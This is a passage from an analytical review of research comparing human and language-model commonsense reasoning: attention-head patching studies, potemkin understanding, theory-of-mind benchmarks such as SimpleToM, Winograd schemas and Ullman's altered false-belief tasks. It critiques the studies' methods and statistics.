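One pair is about dropping a glass. When the story said that Ali was standing on carpet, 82% of participants correctly answered that the glass doesn't break. In the reversed version, the glass breaks, and participants had to say whether Ali was standing on tile or carpet. All of them chose tile, as did Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025. But Gemma strongly favored "breaks" for the glass dropped on carpet, so it could use the difference between the two floors only when reasoning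 from the outcome back to the floor.

Studdiford and Lupyan recruited people online in January 2025 and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. The remaining 142 averaged 71%. Most of the 46 models were small and had public weights. The best of these, Gemma 4 31B, only matched the human average, well behind DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%). Gemma 4 12B's pattern of errors was closest to people's, but it was right only 61% of the time.

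People did worst when an event in the story made no difference to the thing in question. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed the state of an object, such as making it wet, and 79% of the time when it didn't. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%. The same types of problem were also hard for models. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma 4 12B's preference for the right answer was 0.89.

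Other problems described Ali turning around, which doesn't change what is north of him. People were right 64% of the time when the thing to the north was a distant place such as Chicago, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. Content does seem to matter here, though not for the reason Studdiford and Lupyan give. They suggest that a painting brings a museum to mind, where people don't usually think in compass directions, and say that people accordingly did better with nearby things when the question was about front, back, left and right. But the averages they report show the opposite, with 67% for nearby things and 75% for distant ones.

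The largest effect came from a second set of 96 problems, made by putting 16 different objects into each of six stories. In one story, an object is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants say whether the object gets warmer or colder. When the object was coffee, 79% correctly said colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

To find out whether people were just being careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group, whose size they give as 70 in some places and 49 in another. Participants saw again the problems they had got wrong, and then justified their answers. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were nearly four times as high if the first answer had been wrong than if it had been right, and some people defended their wrong answers. That comparison requires repeating problems that people first got right, but the description of the procedure doesn't mention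 any. Still, the errors were probably not just due to carelessness.

### Content heads and abstraction heads

The same answers could come from recipes or from a good theory that people and models apply unreliably. To find out which, Studdiford and Lupyan used patching to sort the attention heads of open models into two kinds.

For each problem, they wrote three variants that change the answer, such as by replacing "North" with "South", and three that shouldn't, such as by replacing the painting with a vase. They then estimated how much each head's activity on a variant would alter the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. A is the average effect for variants that change the answer, and C is the average for the others. The heads with the highest C − A were the most *content-sensitive*, and those with the highest A − C were the most *abstraction-sensitive*.

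Studdiford and Lupyan found both kinds of head in every model they examined, which is evidence that these models represent more than surface details. But the activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get wrong, even after controlling for the type of problem and how common its word sequences were.

Next they set heads to zero, from a few up to half of all the heads in the model. When they removed content-sensitive heads from Gemma 4 12B, the match with people's accuracy fell quickly. On average, the correlation was about 0.2 lower than when they removed the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match even less than removing heads at random. They found the same pattern, somewhat weaker, across 15 open models. They conclude that models answer like people by matching patterns, and that people's everyday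 reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching too.

### Is the stew answer a mistake?

The stew result is less damning than it looks because the question is underspecified. Readers normally assume that the details in a story matter, so if there is stew on the table and Ali turns on the stove, he is presumably about to heat the stew. It is also unclear whether the stew starts out hot. Stew straight from the fridge would get warmer on the table even with the stove off. Coffee on a table has usually just been made, so it is likely to be cooling.

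When a question has only two options, a small difference in these assumptions can produce a huge difference in scores. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that the coffee starts out hot and a 40% chance that the stew does, and that whatever isn't hot will get warmer. Since the instructions ask for the more likely answer, everyone will say the coffee gets colder and the stew gets warmer. Accuracy will be 100% for coffee and 0% for stew, even though everyone reasoned the same way about both. A better test would say that the stew is hot and stays on the table. If people still said it gets warmer, their answer would be much harder to defend.

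People also did well when the problem was reversed. With soup in place of stew, only 31% correctly said that the soup gets colder on the table. But when the story said that the soup gets colder and asked where it was, 95% chose the table over the stove. They clearly know that turning on a stove doesn't heat soup that isn't on it. Perhaps they didn't think of this until the options suggested it, or perhaps they read the first version as a story about cooking.

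Other errors are harder to excuse because they contradict the story. In one problem, Ali knocks over a glass that the story describes as empty, and 38% of people said that the table gets wet. In another, he throws a baseball forward while the window is behind him, and more than half said that the window breaks. A recipe such as "knocked-over glasses make tables wet" would produce the first error.

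The scoring adds some noise to the 71% figure. In the answer key, a glass breaks when Ali bumps the table it stands on, although most glasses would survive that. A bowling ball is also marked as still close to Ali after he throws it, and only about 10% of participants agreed. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of how well people reason, because it measures agreement with a key in which the answer marked correct is sometimes the more familiar association.

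### Resembling people and being right

The experiments on attention heads mainly explain why a model's errors resemble people's, not how it gets answers right. A correlation reflects only differences between problems. Suppose people are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time on three problems, and a model's preference for the right answer is 8, 3 and −2, where a positive number means a correct answer. The correlation is perfect. If removing a head lowers all three preferences by 5, to 3, −2 and −7, the model gets one problem right instead of two, but the correlation is still perfect. An abstract representation that helped equally with every problem would therefore seem useless by this measure.

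Studdiford and Lupyan also measured the effect on correct answers, with mixed results. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the preference for right answers slightly more than removing random heads did. Their figures seem to show the reverse for Gemma 4 12B. In both analyses, removing abstraction-sensitive heads did the least harm. This gives their view some support, since it suggests that these models don't rely much on the heads that track what matters to the answer. But other heads may be able to perform the same function when those are removed.

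The two kinds of head also don't correspond neatly to theories and recipes. For example, one change reverses the answer by replacing "turns on the light" with "blows out the candle". A head that responds to this change counts as abstraction-sensitive, even if it only contributes to a rule that turning on lights makes rooms brighter. To establish that the head belongs to a theory, researchers would have to show that it plays the same part in other problems about light.

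Similar errors do not show that people and models reason the same way, either. Models learn from stories people wrote, in which a stove that someone turns on usually heats the food just mentioned. A model could learn to expect this without having anything else in common with how people think about heat. The experiments remove parts of models, so any conclusion about people from them is an analogy.

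The most accurate models resembled people least. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't draw strong conclusions about these models because they didn't examine them internally. They suspect that the models learned, perhaps in post-training, to work in a way that suits the task, rather than acquiring more abstract representations. The opposite guess is about as reasonable. Researchers with enough computing power could investigate the question in DeepSeek-R1, since DeepSeek has published the model's weights. R1 still shared some of people's difficulties, though, because it tended to write longer reasoning for the problems that people more often got wrong.

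### Why recipes might be enough

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that abstract models are useful for well-defined problems, but that most everyday problems are open-ended and depend on the particular things involved. They don't regard pattern matching as a poor substitute for real reasoning. Knowing that people heat stew on stoves and drink coffee at tables normally helps. Arithmetic and formal logic require people to ignore content. People find both hard and often use diagrams or pen and paper.

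This is a good reason to expect content to influence people's answers. It is a weaker reason to think they lack a theory, because applying a good theory of heat also requires knowing what kind of thing is on the table and how hot it is. Another explanation, which Studdiford and Lupyan mention but don't favor, is that people reason from a model of the situation but have limited time and memory for it. If so, more time or a clearer description should reduce the errors. Lupyan's earlier result with 798 suggests extra time doesn't always help.

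They also concede that their results don't show that language models lack models of the world, or that people can't use abstract ones. A person who says that the painting is now south of Ali can step back and see the mistake. Her answers to the other questions after that would reveal more than the original error. If she then gets the mountain, the vase and the city right too, she has corrected something that those answers share, but if she repeats the mistake about the city, she has only learned about paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan asked people to justify their answers, but they didn't correct one answer and then test the others.

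## Whether models can use what they explain

If an explanation expresses understanding, whoever gives it should be able to apply it. A student who can explain what a haiku is should also be able to write one, or fill in a missing line. If common sense is a theory, explaining and applying draw on the same knowledge, so they should mostly succeed or fail together. Ryle would expect one to succeed where the other fails, and in people this sometimes happens, as when someone states the rule for even numbers and still calls 798 odd. Several research groups have tried to measure how often this happens in language models.

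### Keystones and potemkins

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A good exam can therefore reveal whether a student has understood, even though it contains very few of the questions an examiner could ask. For example, someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

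They define this formally using every string of text that bears on a concept, such as a possible definition or example. An *interpretation* f assigns each string x a value of 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. One interpretation, c, is correct, and H is the set of all interpretations that a person might have, including c. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that if f belongs to H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c. In other words, a person who misunderstands the concept would get at least one keystone question wrong.

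Suppose people have only three ideas about the syllables in a haiku: 5-7-5 (which is correct), 5-8-5 and 7-5-7. Asking whether a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables is a haiku is then enough for a keystone, because only people with the right idea will say yes. But a language model might accept any three-line poem with 17 syllables, so it would answer that question correctly and also accept a poem with lines of 6, 6 and 5. The question works for people only because none of them has the model's misunderstanding.

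Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of that name. A *potemkin* is any question about a concept that a model gets wrong after answering the keystone questions correctly. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. It would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. This is a good argument against treating a high score on a medical or law exam as proof that a model understands the subject. How much it matters in practice depends on how common potemkins are.

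### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that correctly defined a concept could also use it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The main test produced 3,159 labelled items and covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

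The models had to use each concept in three ways. In the classifying task, they said whether an example was a case of the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generating task, the models wrote examples that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became a case of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

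Models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they got about 27.5% of answers wrong in classifying, 40% in generating and 40% in editing. Mancoridis and colleagues report these as potemkin rates of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40. They doubled only the error rate for classifying, where the questions were yes-or-no and guessing gets half of them wrong, so that guessing would score 1.

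In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to write text that followed the scheme. When the researchers asked whether its words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

A correct definition was therefore poor evidence that these models could use a concept. We would expect this if a model had learned definitions from one kind of text and examples from another, with little to connect them. But the result doesn't show that the models used recipes. A model could consistently apply one idea of slant rhyme that differs from the definition it gives.

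### How far the failures are failures of understanding

The doubling makes the results look worse than they are, since many readers will take 0.55 to mean that models got more than half the answers wrong. Halving all three rates would make the results look better than they are. A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. In response, they present selected errors that no person who understood the concept would make. These errors show that some of the failures are unlike people's, but not how many.

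Some of the tasks are hard even for someone who understands the concept. One type of prompt asks for a game with an equilibrium in which a player chooses the first of two actions with a given probability, say 0.3. The payoffs must leave the other player indifferent between her own two actions. Suppose her first action gives her a payoff of 8 or 2, depending on whether her opponent chooses his first or second action, and her second gives her 1 or 5. She is then indifferent, because 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 both equal 3.8. The opponent's payoffs have to satisfy a similar condition. An economics student could know exactly what this kind of equilibrium is and still make a mistake without pen and paper.

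In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 got only about 9% of classifications wrong but failed 63% of the time when it had to construct an example. Gemini 2.0 failed to construct a single correct example in game theory, but only 18% of its examples of psychological biases were wrong. The figures for constructing examples are very rough because each rests on about ten answers or fewer. Still, these results make it unlikely that a model has one general ability to use the concepts it can define.

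The bias labels are also open to dispute. Three psychologists judged whether each Reddit post showed a given bias, and the majority vote set the label. Whether an anxious post about a boyfriend counts as catastrophizing can be a judgment call, so a model's answer can be marked wrong even if one of the three psychologists agreed with it. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these wrong, barely better than guessing. Some of these errors probably reflect disagreement about the post rather than ignorance of the concept. Errors about haiku and rhyme schemes are much harder to explain this way.

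A definition is also a doubtful keystone even for people, since many students memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might not credit someone with understanding the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. Someone who answers 95% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would meet that standard for only about 60% of concepts.

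The formal definition is just as strict, since it counts an interpretation as a misunderstanding if it differs from the correct one on a single string. By that standard, a person who calls 798 odd has a potemkin understanding of even numbers. Most people would say that she understands even numbers and made a mistake. Showing that models are different in kind would require comparing how often people and models make such mistakes.

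The 27.5% and 40% figures also come from models released before mid-2025, so it would be wrong to quote them as error rates for 2026 models.

### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept might have the wrong idea of it or no settled idea. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. The *incoherence score* is the proportion of these judgments that contradict what the model had been asked to produce, doubled so that random guessing scores 1.

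The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. That means o3-mini contradicted itself in about 1.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 32%. This range suggests that learning from text doesn't make incoherence unavoidable. Training a model to reason before it answers may help, since the model can check an example before offering it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without it, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 0.16, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

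A coherent model may still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, but it got more than half of its edits wrong. Consistent mistakes are closer to human ones, such as those of a person who thinks that every haiku has a middle line of eight syllables. They may come from a false but systematic idea, though a heuristic recipe can also produce them. For example, a model that both writes and recognizes slant rhymes by matching the last letter will always be consistent.

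In a second test of self-agreement, each model answered exam questions and, for each one it got right, wrote five new questions about the same concept. It answered the new questions, produced a subtly wrong version of each answer and graded both. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, a rate the researchers double and report as 0.62. They call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model may also approve of its own wrong answers.

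The two tests rank the models very differently. Gemini 2.0 was among the most coherent in the first test but had the highest rate of disagreement in the second, 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an incoherence score of 0.61 in the first test but the lowest rate of disagreement in the second, 0.36. If both tests measured how well a model's ideas fit together, their results should be more alike. The second may partly measure proofreading, since noticing a subtle error in a long answer is difficult even for someone who understands the subject.

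*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) had already tested models on questions about their own output. It described a failure that is roughly the reverse of reciting a definition without being able to use it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could produce good text but had trouble answering questions about it. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then claimed that they had sketched only one. On 10 of 13 collections of language tasks, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing a suitable response but worse at picking the right response from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven of the 13.

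GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were close to the right one. The paper suggests that training rewards a model for producing text and encourages comprehension only as far as it helps with that. In comparing models with people, the researchers assumed without testing that people can answer questions about what they have written. Both models tested are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

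### Mary and the moldy chips

Sonnets and equilibria are things people learn in class. The commonsense counterpart is a question about what someone knows, followed by a question about what she will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a test of this kind with the help of language models. It has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and a shopper named Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

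1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are moldy? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay for them.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question tests *explicit* theory of mind, which means recognizing what someone knows or believes. The other two test *applied* theory of mind, which means using that to predict or judge an action. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out that Mary can't see through the can. Three people had to approve each story and its two possible actions, and about two-thirds of the original 3,600 stories failed.

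Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, later including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
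| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The scores far below 50% are the most revealing, because a model that was guessing would not get them. GPT-4o judged most of the actions as if the person had known what only the reader knows. In another story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbor sees her walking toward the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep his distance and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it gave the same answer, reasoning that he would put safety first because the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, without addressing whether he knew the snake was there.

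This looks like a recipe, something like "people keep away from venomous snakes". The recipe is right whenever people know about the snake, but it doesn't cover the case in which they don't. In a connected folk psychology, we would use the answer to the first question to answer the second, as we do when we predict that Nora will go to the hall drawer.

The judgment question is less clear than the other two. Paying for moldy chips is a bad outcome for Mary, and someone who calls the purchase unreasonable may mean only that it turned out badly. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so this ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it is still a reason to rely more on the predictions than on the judgments.

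The high scores on the first question should be interpreted more cautiously than they usually are. In every story, the main character is unaware of the important fact, so the right answer is always no. A model that always answered no would score 100% without tracking what the character knows. Some small models may be doing something like this. A version of Llama with 1 billion weights scored 91.8%, while a version with 3 billion scored 62.1%, which would be surprising if the question measured only how well a model tracks what people know.

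A correct prediction also doesn't prove that a model used the person's belief. Customers who carry chips to a cashier normally pay for them, so a model could answer correctly by following the shopping script that Schank and Abelson described, without considering what Mary knows. Failure on this test is therefore more informative than success. A better version would pair each story with another in which the person does know, for example because the chips are in a clear bag. A model would then have to change all three answers together, which it could not do just by habitually saying no or following a shopping script.

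Results also varied a good deal with the kind of story. Models predicted behavior about as well as they recognized awareness in stories about health products with hidden faults, but much less well in most other settings. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert to health topics. Some large models also judged actions better in stories about something hidden in a container, perhaps because these resemble the experiment with pencils in a candy box. If these guesses are right, what the models have learned about unaware people is partly specific to certain topics.

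### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Telling models to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Telling them to think step by step helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predict behavior, but not Llama-3.1-405B. With that prompt, none of the three judged more than 40% of the actions correctly. The most effective method by far was to remind the model of its earlier answer by putting the question about awareness and that answer before the next question.

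*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated this with three smaller models. It defines the *explicit-to-applied gap* as a model's accuracy on explicit questions minus its accuracy on applied ones. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the person knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the person's behavior only 28.9% of the time, a gap of 70.5 percentage points. With the reminder, its accuracy at predicting behavior rose to 63.2%.

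| Model | Behavior, alone | Behavior, reminded | Judgment, alone | Judgment, reminded | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 | Gu and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 34.0 | Saxena and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 85.4 | Saxena and colleagues |
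| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 17.6 | Saxena and colleagues |

If a model's predictions and judgments both depended on the same view of what Mary knows, the reminder should improve both. It did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for Llama-3.1-8B it added 34 points to the predictions and only 8 to the judgments. Davies proposed a similar test of revision, in which correcting one thing should change every answer that depends on it. By that test, Claude's predictions and judgments rely more on a shared view of what Mary knows than Llama's do.

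Saxena and colleagues also gave models a worked example, a question about behavior in a similar story with its correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B then predicted behavior correctly 66.0% of the time, but its accuracy at judging whether behavior was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If it had learned from the example that people act on what they know, it should not have become worse at these judgments. It may instead have learned which kind of option to choose when the question is about what happens next.

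The exact percentages may depend heavily on how researchers read off a model's answer. Gu and colleagues had models generate their answers, while Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability that the model gave to the wording of each option and counted the more probable one. Both groups tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same stories without any reminder. In the judgments that Gu and colleagues report, Llama scored 54.6% and Qwen 23.4%. Saxena and colleagues report the opposite order, with Qwen at 74.0% and Llama at 26.2%. The difference in method may be the cause, though that is only a guess. A gap of 70 points for one small model under one scoring method may therefore not be a fixed property of the model.

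### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues set out two hypotheses about the gap. The model may lack some of the ability needed to infer what a person will do from what she knows, or it may have the relevant knowledge but not reliably use it when simply asked the question. A better prompt may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first calls for a better model.

The large effect of the reminder seems to favor the view that the model has the ability but doesn't use it. The reminder adds no facts to the story and the model's own answer. If the model couldn't infer from Mary's ignorance that she would pay for the chips, repeating that she is ignorant shouldn't help.

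But the reminder supplies part of the reasoning. To predict what Mary will do, a model has to work out what she knows, notice that this matters, and draw the conclusion about her action. The reminder gives the result of the first step and strongly hints at the second, so the model only has to do the third. Noticing what matters is a large part of understanding. If a student could solve a physics problem only after the teacher said "remember friction", we would not say that she had understood it all along and merely failed to use her knowledge.

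The reminder could also improve a model's score by triggering another recipe, without any reasoning from belief to action. If the prompt asks whether someone is aware of a problem, and the answer is no, the model might favor whatever people do when nothing is wrong. A false reminder saying that Mary is aware of the mold could test this. A model that reasons from what she knows should then predict that she will report it and be able to say what else she would do, such as put the can back or warn another customer.

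Worked examples are even weaker evidence, because they add information. Saxena and colleagues propose a method that also adds information. It briefly trains a small number of added weights on answered questions, then resets them before the next case. Combined with the reminder, this method raised Llama's behavior predictions from 63.2% to 69.7%. But the model could have learned the right kind of answer from those questions without ever having had the knowledge that the second hypothesis attributes to it.

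Results from GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its judgments were right 3.1% of the time at first and 42.2% of the time after it was given one worked example from an entirely different kind of story. The example can't have contained any information about the people in the new story. It may have shown the model how to approach such questions, or it may only have made one of the two answers more likely. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate these effects.

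They conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can achieve, but that improvement with help doesn't prove the models had the knowledge from the start. Repeated mistakes don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either, because a prompt the researchers didn't try might have worked.

### Other tests and stronger models

The gap is much smaller on other tests. On OpenToM, which has longer stories about several characters, Saxena and colleagues found gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points for the same three models. On DynToM, which follows people's beliefs and feelings through five scenes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones.

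A small gap can also mean that a model is bad at both kinds of question, and the three models answered only 35% to 47% of OpenToM's explicit questions correctly. OpenToM's explicit and applied questions are also less closely related than those about Mary and the chips. For example, an explicit question asks how Amir feels when Diego throws a scarf into a donation bin, and an applied question asks how, from Amir's point of view, this changes the fullness of the basket that held the scarf. Knowing the answer to one might not enable a model to work out the other.

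DynToM provides the best evidence of a missing ability. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene. The table should have fixed the errors if the models' only problem was failing to recall mental states. Yet overall accuracy was only 42.2% for Qwen, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven or eight options per question. Even with the table, these models mostly failed to say how a person's beliefs had changed. They may have had trouble with its format, but better recall of mental states would evidently not have been enough.

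All three models are small, with 7 to 20 billion weights, and Saxena and colleagues leave open what happens in larger ones. Scoring the options directly may also put GPT-oss-20B at a disadvantage, because it is a reasoning model and this method doesn't let it write out its steps before answering.

Gu and colleagues also found this gap in GPT-5, a reasoning model, so it is not confined to small models or to those that answer at once. GPT-5 almost always said correctly that the person was unaware, but it got more than a third of the predictions and 60% of the judgments wrong. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites another study in which frontier models could report what a partner believed but scored 0% on the hardest tests of acting on it. Those tests also require planning and coordination, so the score could have several causes and is weaker evidence about the use of beliefs than the results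 on Mary's story.

Newer models have not always done better. The oldest of OpenAI's reasoning models in the test, o1-preview from 2024, predicted behavior correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the finished o1 and 64.4% for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 also did better than GPT-5 on both applied questions. These results make it hard to predict whether the models of 2026 would do better or worse. They also suggest that the gap depends on details of training and not just on general capability, since GPT-5 is far better than o1-preview at most other things.

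## Whether correct answers survive a change in the case

A model can predict that Mary will pay for the moldy chips by reasoning from what she knows or by following a script about what shoppers usually do. Researchers can tell which it did only by changing the story so that the two methods lead to different answers.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on *Winograd schemas*. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, with a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

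A rule that ignores the changed word can't get both sentences of a pair right. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets one right and the other wrong. The designers also excluded schemas that are too easy. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reject one about women who stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic, since solving it requires only knowing that pills can't be pregnant. They prefer a story in which a customer stabs a bank teller. If "he" then goes to the emergency room, "he" is the teller, but if the police take "him" to the station, "he" is the customer. Readers seem to work this out from what they know about wounds and crimes.

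The challenge was held as a contest only once, in 2016. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that the best of four programs got 58% in the first round, which used pronouns from ordinary texts, and that none reached the round with real schemas. By the end of 2019, networks trained on large amounts of text and then on similar problems had passed 90% on the schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concludes that solving schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who both worked on that paper, had developed the challenge with Levesque and had expected any system that could solve the schemas to know a great deal more.

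Kocijan and colleagues reproduce an email that Douglas Hofstadter sent Davis in February 2011, long before any program did well. Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without making progress on understanding. The email suggests that critics did not simply change their standard after machines succeeded.

Pairing doesn't rule out recipes that use the changed word, however. One such recipe is "if something doesn't fit in a container, 'too large' describes the thing and 'too small' describes the container". It solves both halves of Levesque's schema, but a program that applied it to every sentence about a thing and its container would fail on "the trophy rattles around in the suitcase because it is too large", where "it" is the suitcase. Someone who understands sizes and containers can handle all of these sentences, so testing several different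 changes to a case reveals much more than testing one.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief tasks as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. When Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

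*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changes the story slightly so that Sam no longer has any reason to think the bag contains chocolate.

| Version of the story | Should Sam believe it is chocolate? | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original | Yes | 99% |
| The bag is clear plastic | No | 95% |
| Sam can't read | No | 98% |
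| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | No | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | No | 87% |

The recipe "people believe what the label says" would produce all five answers. It gives the right answer to the standard version of the task, and probably to most versions in the model's training text.

The answers about the clear bag are also inconsistent with each other. When the text said that Sam was delighted to find the bag and left a blank for the food she loves, GPT-3.5 favored popcorn over chocolate, 58% to 36%. If both answers had depended on what Sam can see, they should have changed together. Even the preference for popcorn was sensitive to formatting. Ullman had first reported that GPT-3.5 favored chocolate here too, and traced this to an extra space he had accidentally typed before one sentence.

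Ullman changed another of Kosinski's stories in the same way. In the original, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But when Ullman had both men return and asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model assigned "basket" a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, we should not credit it with 99% of the ability to multiply. The argument holds if the machine fails consistently, but people who can multiply also make mistakes with large numbers. Ullman found failures in eight altered stories, so they are unlikely to be occasional mistakes, but he tested only one model.

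The stories also put misleading emphasis on the label. A reader may assume that Sam reads it for a reason, and Ullman found that it had a strong effect when the story ended with Sam reading it. This might partly excuse the answer about the clear bag, but not the answer given when Sam wrote the label herself.

### Looking and recognizing

Perhaps GPT-3.5 understood beliefs but did not realize that people can see through clear plastic. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this and similar explanations in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In their stories, a woman finds a clear container with the wrong label, such as ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which food she loves. The researchers spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time and ran each version 20 times.

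A June 2023 version of GPT-4 got about 20% right when the story said only that the container was transparent. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone can see inside. The score rose to between 36% and 40% when the story said that the character looks at the container, and to 90% when it said that she looks at it and *recognizes* what is inside. GPT-3.5 reached only 54%, barely better than guessing.

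Pi and colleagues also checked whether the longer text alone explained the improvement. GPT-4 scored 27% with an added sentence in which the woman recognized what the label said, and 56% with one in which she visualized what was inside. The content of the added sentence therefore mattered, not just its length or its mention of her mind.

They conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks into a clear container will recognize what it holds. GPT-4 was not simply repeating the label, since it could work out which food pleased her once it had that fact. But this only partly answers Ullman, because the idea that people usually know what is in front of their eyes is itself a basic part of folk psychology. The improved prompt supplied part of the reasoning that the model should have done, as researchers also did when they reminded models that Mary was unaware of the mold.

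*Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that GPT-4 did as well as people on a large set of false-belief tasks, but that its training data probably included tasks from that set. The review also cites work in which GPT-4 solved the original version of a more complicated Sally-and-Anne task but sometimes failed reworded versions. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the original stories have been public for years.

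### Fruit and films

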